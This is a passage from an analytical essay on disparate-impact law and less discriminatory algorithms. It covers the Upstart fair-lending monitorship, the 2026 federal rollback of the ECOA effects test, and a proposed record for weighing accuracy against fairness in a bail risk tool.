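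The tolerance is unclear because courts and agencies have worded it in several ways, none of which gives a number. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) collects these wordings. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative. Lending guidance used the test of whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means, and hiring guidelines refer to procedures that are "substantially equally valid".

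Laufer and colleagues argue that no definition based only on measured results can work. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid and all of its recent applicants. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to consider, for instance, whether a complicated model merely fits the available data better than a simple one.

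The court must also decide which data to use. Suppose two models look identical during development and the lender picks one arbitrarily, but data from later applicants show that the other has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think the development data give a fairer test of whether the lender did something wrong, while all the data together give a better guide to what it should do next. They don't resolve the conflict between these aims.

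A firm might argue that differences in base rates make a gap in selection rates unavoidable. If half of one group and 20% of an equally large group have the outcome, perfect prediction produces a 30-point gap, and closing it means wrong predictions about at least 15% of people. A firm whose model is already wrong about 15% of people or more therefore can't use this arithmetic as an excuse. However, 15% is the minimum for a rule that knows every outcome in advance, so it doesn't prove that anyone could build a better model from the information available.

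The other defence is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory algorithm can be computationally intractable, but that a firm with full information can efficiently come close. In one experiment on income data, they retrained a model up to 100 times on random samples and kept the version with the smallest gap on separate data. The gap on new data shrank on average, with no loss of usefulness. So a firm can't refuse to search because the best model may be too hard to find, though it may reasonably miss that model.

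Liu and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, which starts by assuming there is none. Their definition requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, which excludes levelling down. The test can miss an alternative if the data are too limited. Wilms and Heitz suggest their frontier as a benchmark for any technology, but it includes rules with a separate threshold for each group. US lenders generally can't use race or sex in a credit model, so a lender may fall short of this frontier without having a lawful alternative.

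### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a lending platform, uses machine learning and data on borrowers' education to predict how loans will perform. In 2020, after the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns about discrimination, the three organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and looked for alternative models whenever the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so the monitor tried other combinations of inputs and settings. It focused on two of the resulting models.

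| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative, while its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss.

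To set a tolerance, the monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary between sets of test data. It found a standard error of 10 points and proposed accepting any less discriminatory model within that range. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 didn't. The monitor also compared a simplified version of Upstart's model with a fairer alternative, which was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. This is weak evidence that such differences shrink over time, because the monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative.

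Upstart objected that the monitor should compare the two models directly on the same data, which is the right way to measure a loss of accuracy. Suppose one model's error varies from 90 to 110 across batches of loans, and another's is exactly 5 points higher on every batch. The second model is clearly less accurate, even though the difference is smaller than the variation between batches. The monitor's tolerance also shrinks with more testing. The monitor estimated that using 15 batches instead of five would reduce the tolerance to about 5 points, but a 6-point loss costs investors the same however many batches the lender tests.

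The monitor was right that a real loss can be too small to matter. Some lenders already tolerate a 5% drop in a measure of accuracy before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same limit when they consider fairer models. Upstart usually required an improvement of at least one point before it updated its model, partly because updates are costly. A tolerance based on what a firm already treats as negligible is easier to defend than one based on sampling error. For larger losses, someone has to decide how much profit or accuracy a higher approval ratio is worth.

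Upstart changed its model before the monitor finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 standard, but rejected the tolerance. The parties never agreed on a different tolerance. Upstart said that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and offered its own method, which the monitor did not validate.

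The monitor warned that if an alternative must exactly match the existing model's accuracy, firms will rarely adopt one, and elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Developers have already optimised the existing model for the chosen accuracy measure, so a fairer model will usually score at least slightly worse on it.

### The law in late 2026

Federal regulators have since withdrawn the lending rule behind this dispute. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page on its equal credit regulation, a rule issued in April 2026 removed the "effects test". The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. GAO's official record of the rule, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists July 21 as its effective date. The bureau expected lower compliance costs but had no data to quantify them,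 and it acknowledged that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

The change is part of a wider policy. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which dates the effects test to 1977. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on October 29, 2026, to overturn the lending rule. Law360 counts this as the second such case (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The bureau's rule doesn't cover the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015.

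In employment, Congress wrote the test into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, so an agency can't repeal it. Federal agencies may stop enforcing it, but rejected applicants can still sue. The hiring guidelines that the government was reportedly close to withdrawing contain both the four-fifths rule and the "substantially equally valid" wording. If the guidelines were withdrawn, employers would have less guidance about what the statute requires.

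New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction by adopting its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That argument is strong against separate thresholds for each race but weaker against choosing between two equally accurate models that both ignore race, although the lender still needs data on race to compare the racial gaps each model produces.

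A lender can face a disparate-impact test under one law but not under another, and the tests may change while a model is in use. A lender that keeps a record of the alternatives it considered can respond to a new standard without reconstructing an old decision.

### What the record should contain

A record for the bail court might look like this, if the court averaged the three parties' weights.

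| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Measures and reasons | Error, because wrong predictions harm defendants and the public; gap in false positive rates, because wrong flags send harmless people to jail |
| Data and scales | Rearrest within two years, used because reoffending is not observed; error and gap both in percentage points |
| Source of the weight | Prosecutor 0.1, judges 0.2, civil rights group 0.9; average 0.4 |
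| Models rejected | Original (14% error, 15-point gap), equalised (20% error, no gap) |
| Range over which the choice holds | λ from 0.3 to 0.6, or 0.35 to 0.5 if the compromise's error is half a point higher |
| Who may reopen the decision | Any of the three parties or a group representing defendants, every two years or if either measure changes by 2 points |

The record should include the weight each party proposed as well as the average. Otherwise readers would not learn that nobody proposed 0.4, or that a vote would have selected the original program. The right to reopen the decision matters because the people a program flags are rarely present when officials choose the weight.

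Critics may object that publishing a number makes a political choice seem technical. "λ = 0.4" looks like the result of a calculation, and few defendants could tell what it means for them. A debate over λ can also distract from whether the court should use predictions to jail people at all. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* discusses a similar worry that technical definitions of fairness may obscure wider ethical concerns, but still considers measurement useful for detecting serious unfairness.

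The court makes the trade-off whether or not it publishes a number. If it chooses the original program over the other two, it acts as if λ were at most 0.3, and without a record nobody can challenge that judgement. The Upstart reports, for example, give the increase in error for each model but withhold the definition of the error measure and the exact approval ratios, so outsiders can't work out how much accuracy the monitor wanted to give up for how much fairness.

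The reply is convincing only if the court explains the consequences along with the number. It could say that it accepts 300 more wrong predictions a year to cut the gap from 15 points to 5, and list using no program among the options it rejected. Opponents could then argue against the trade-off, or against using predictions at all.
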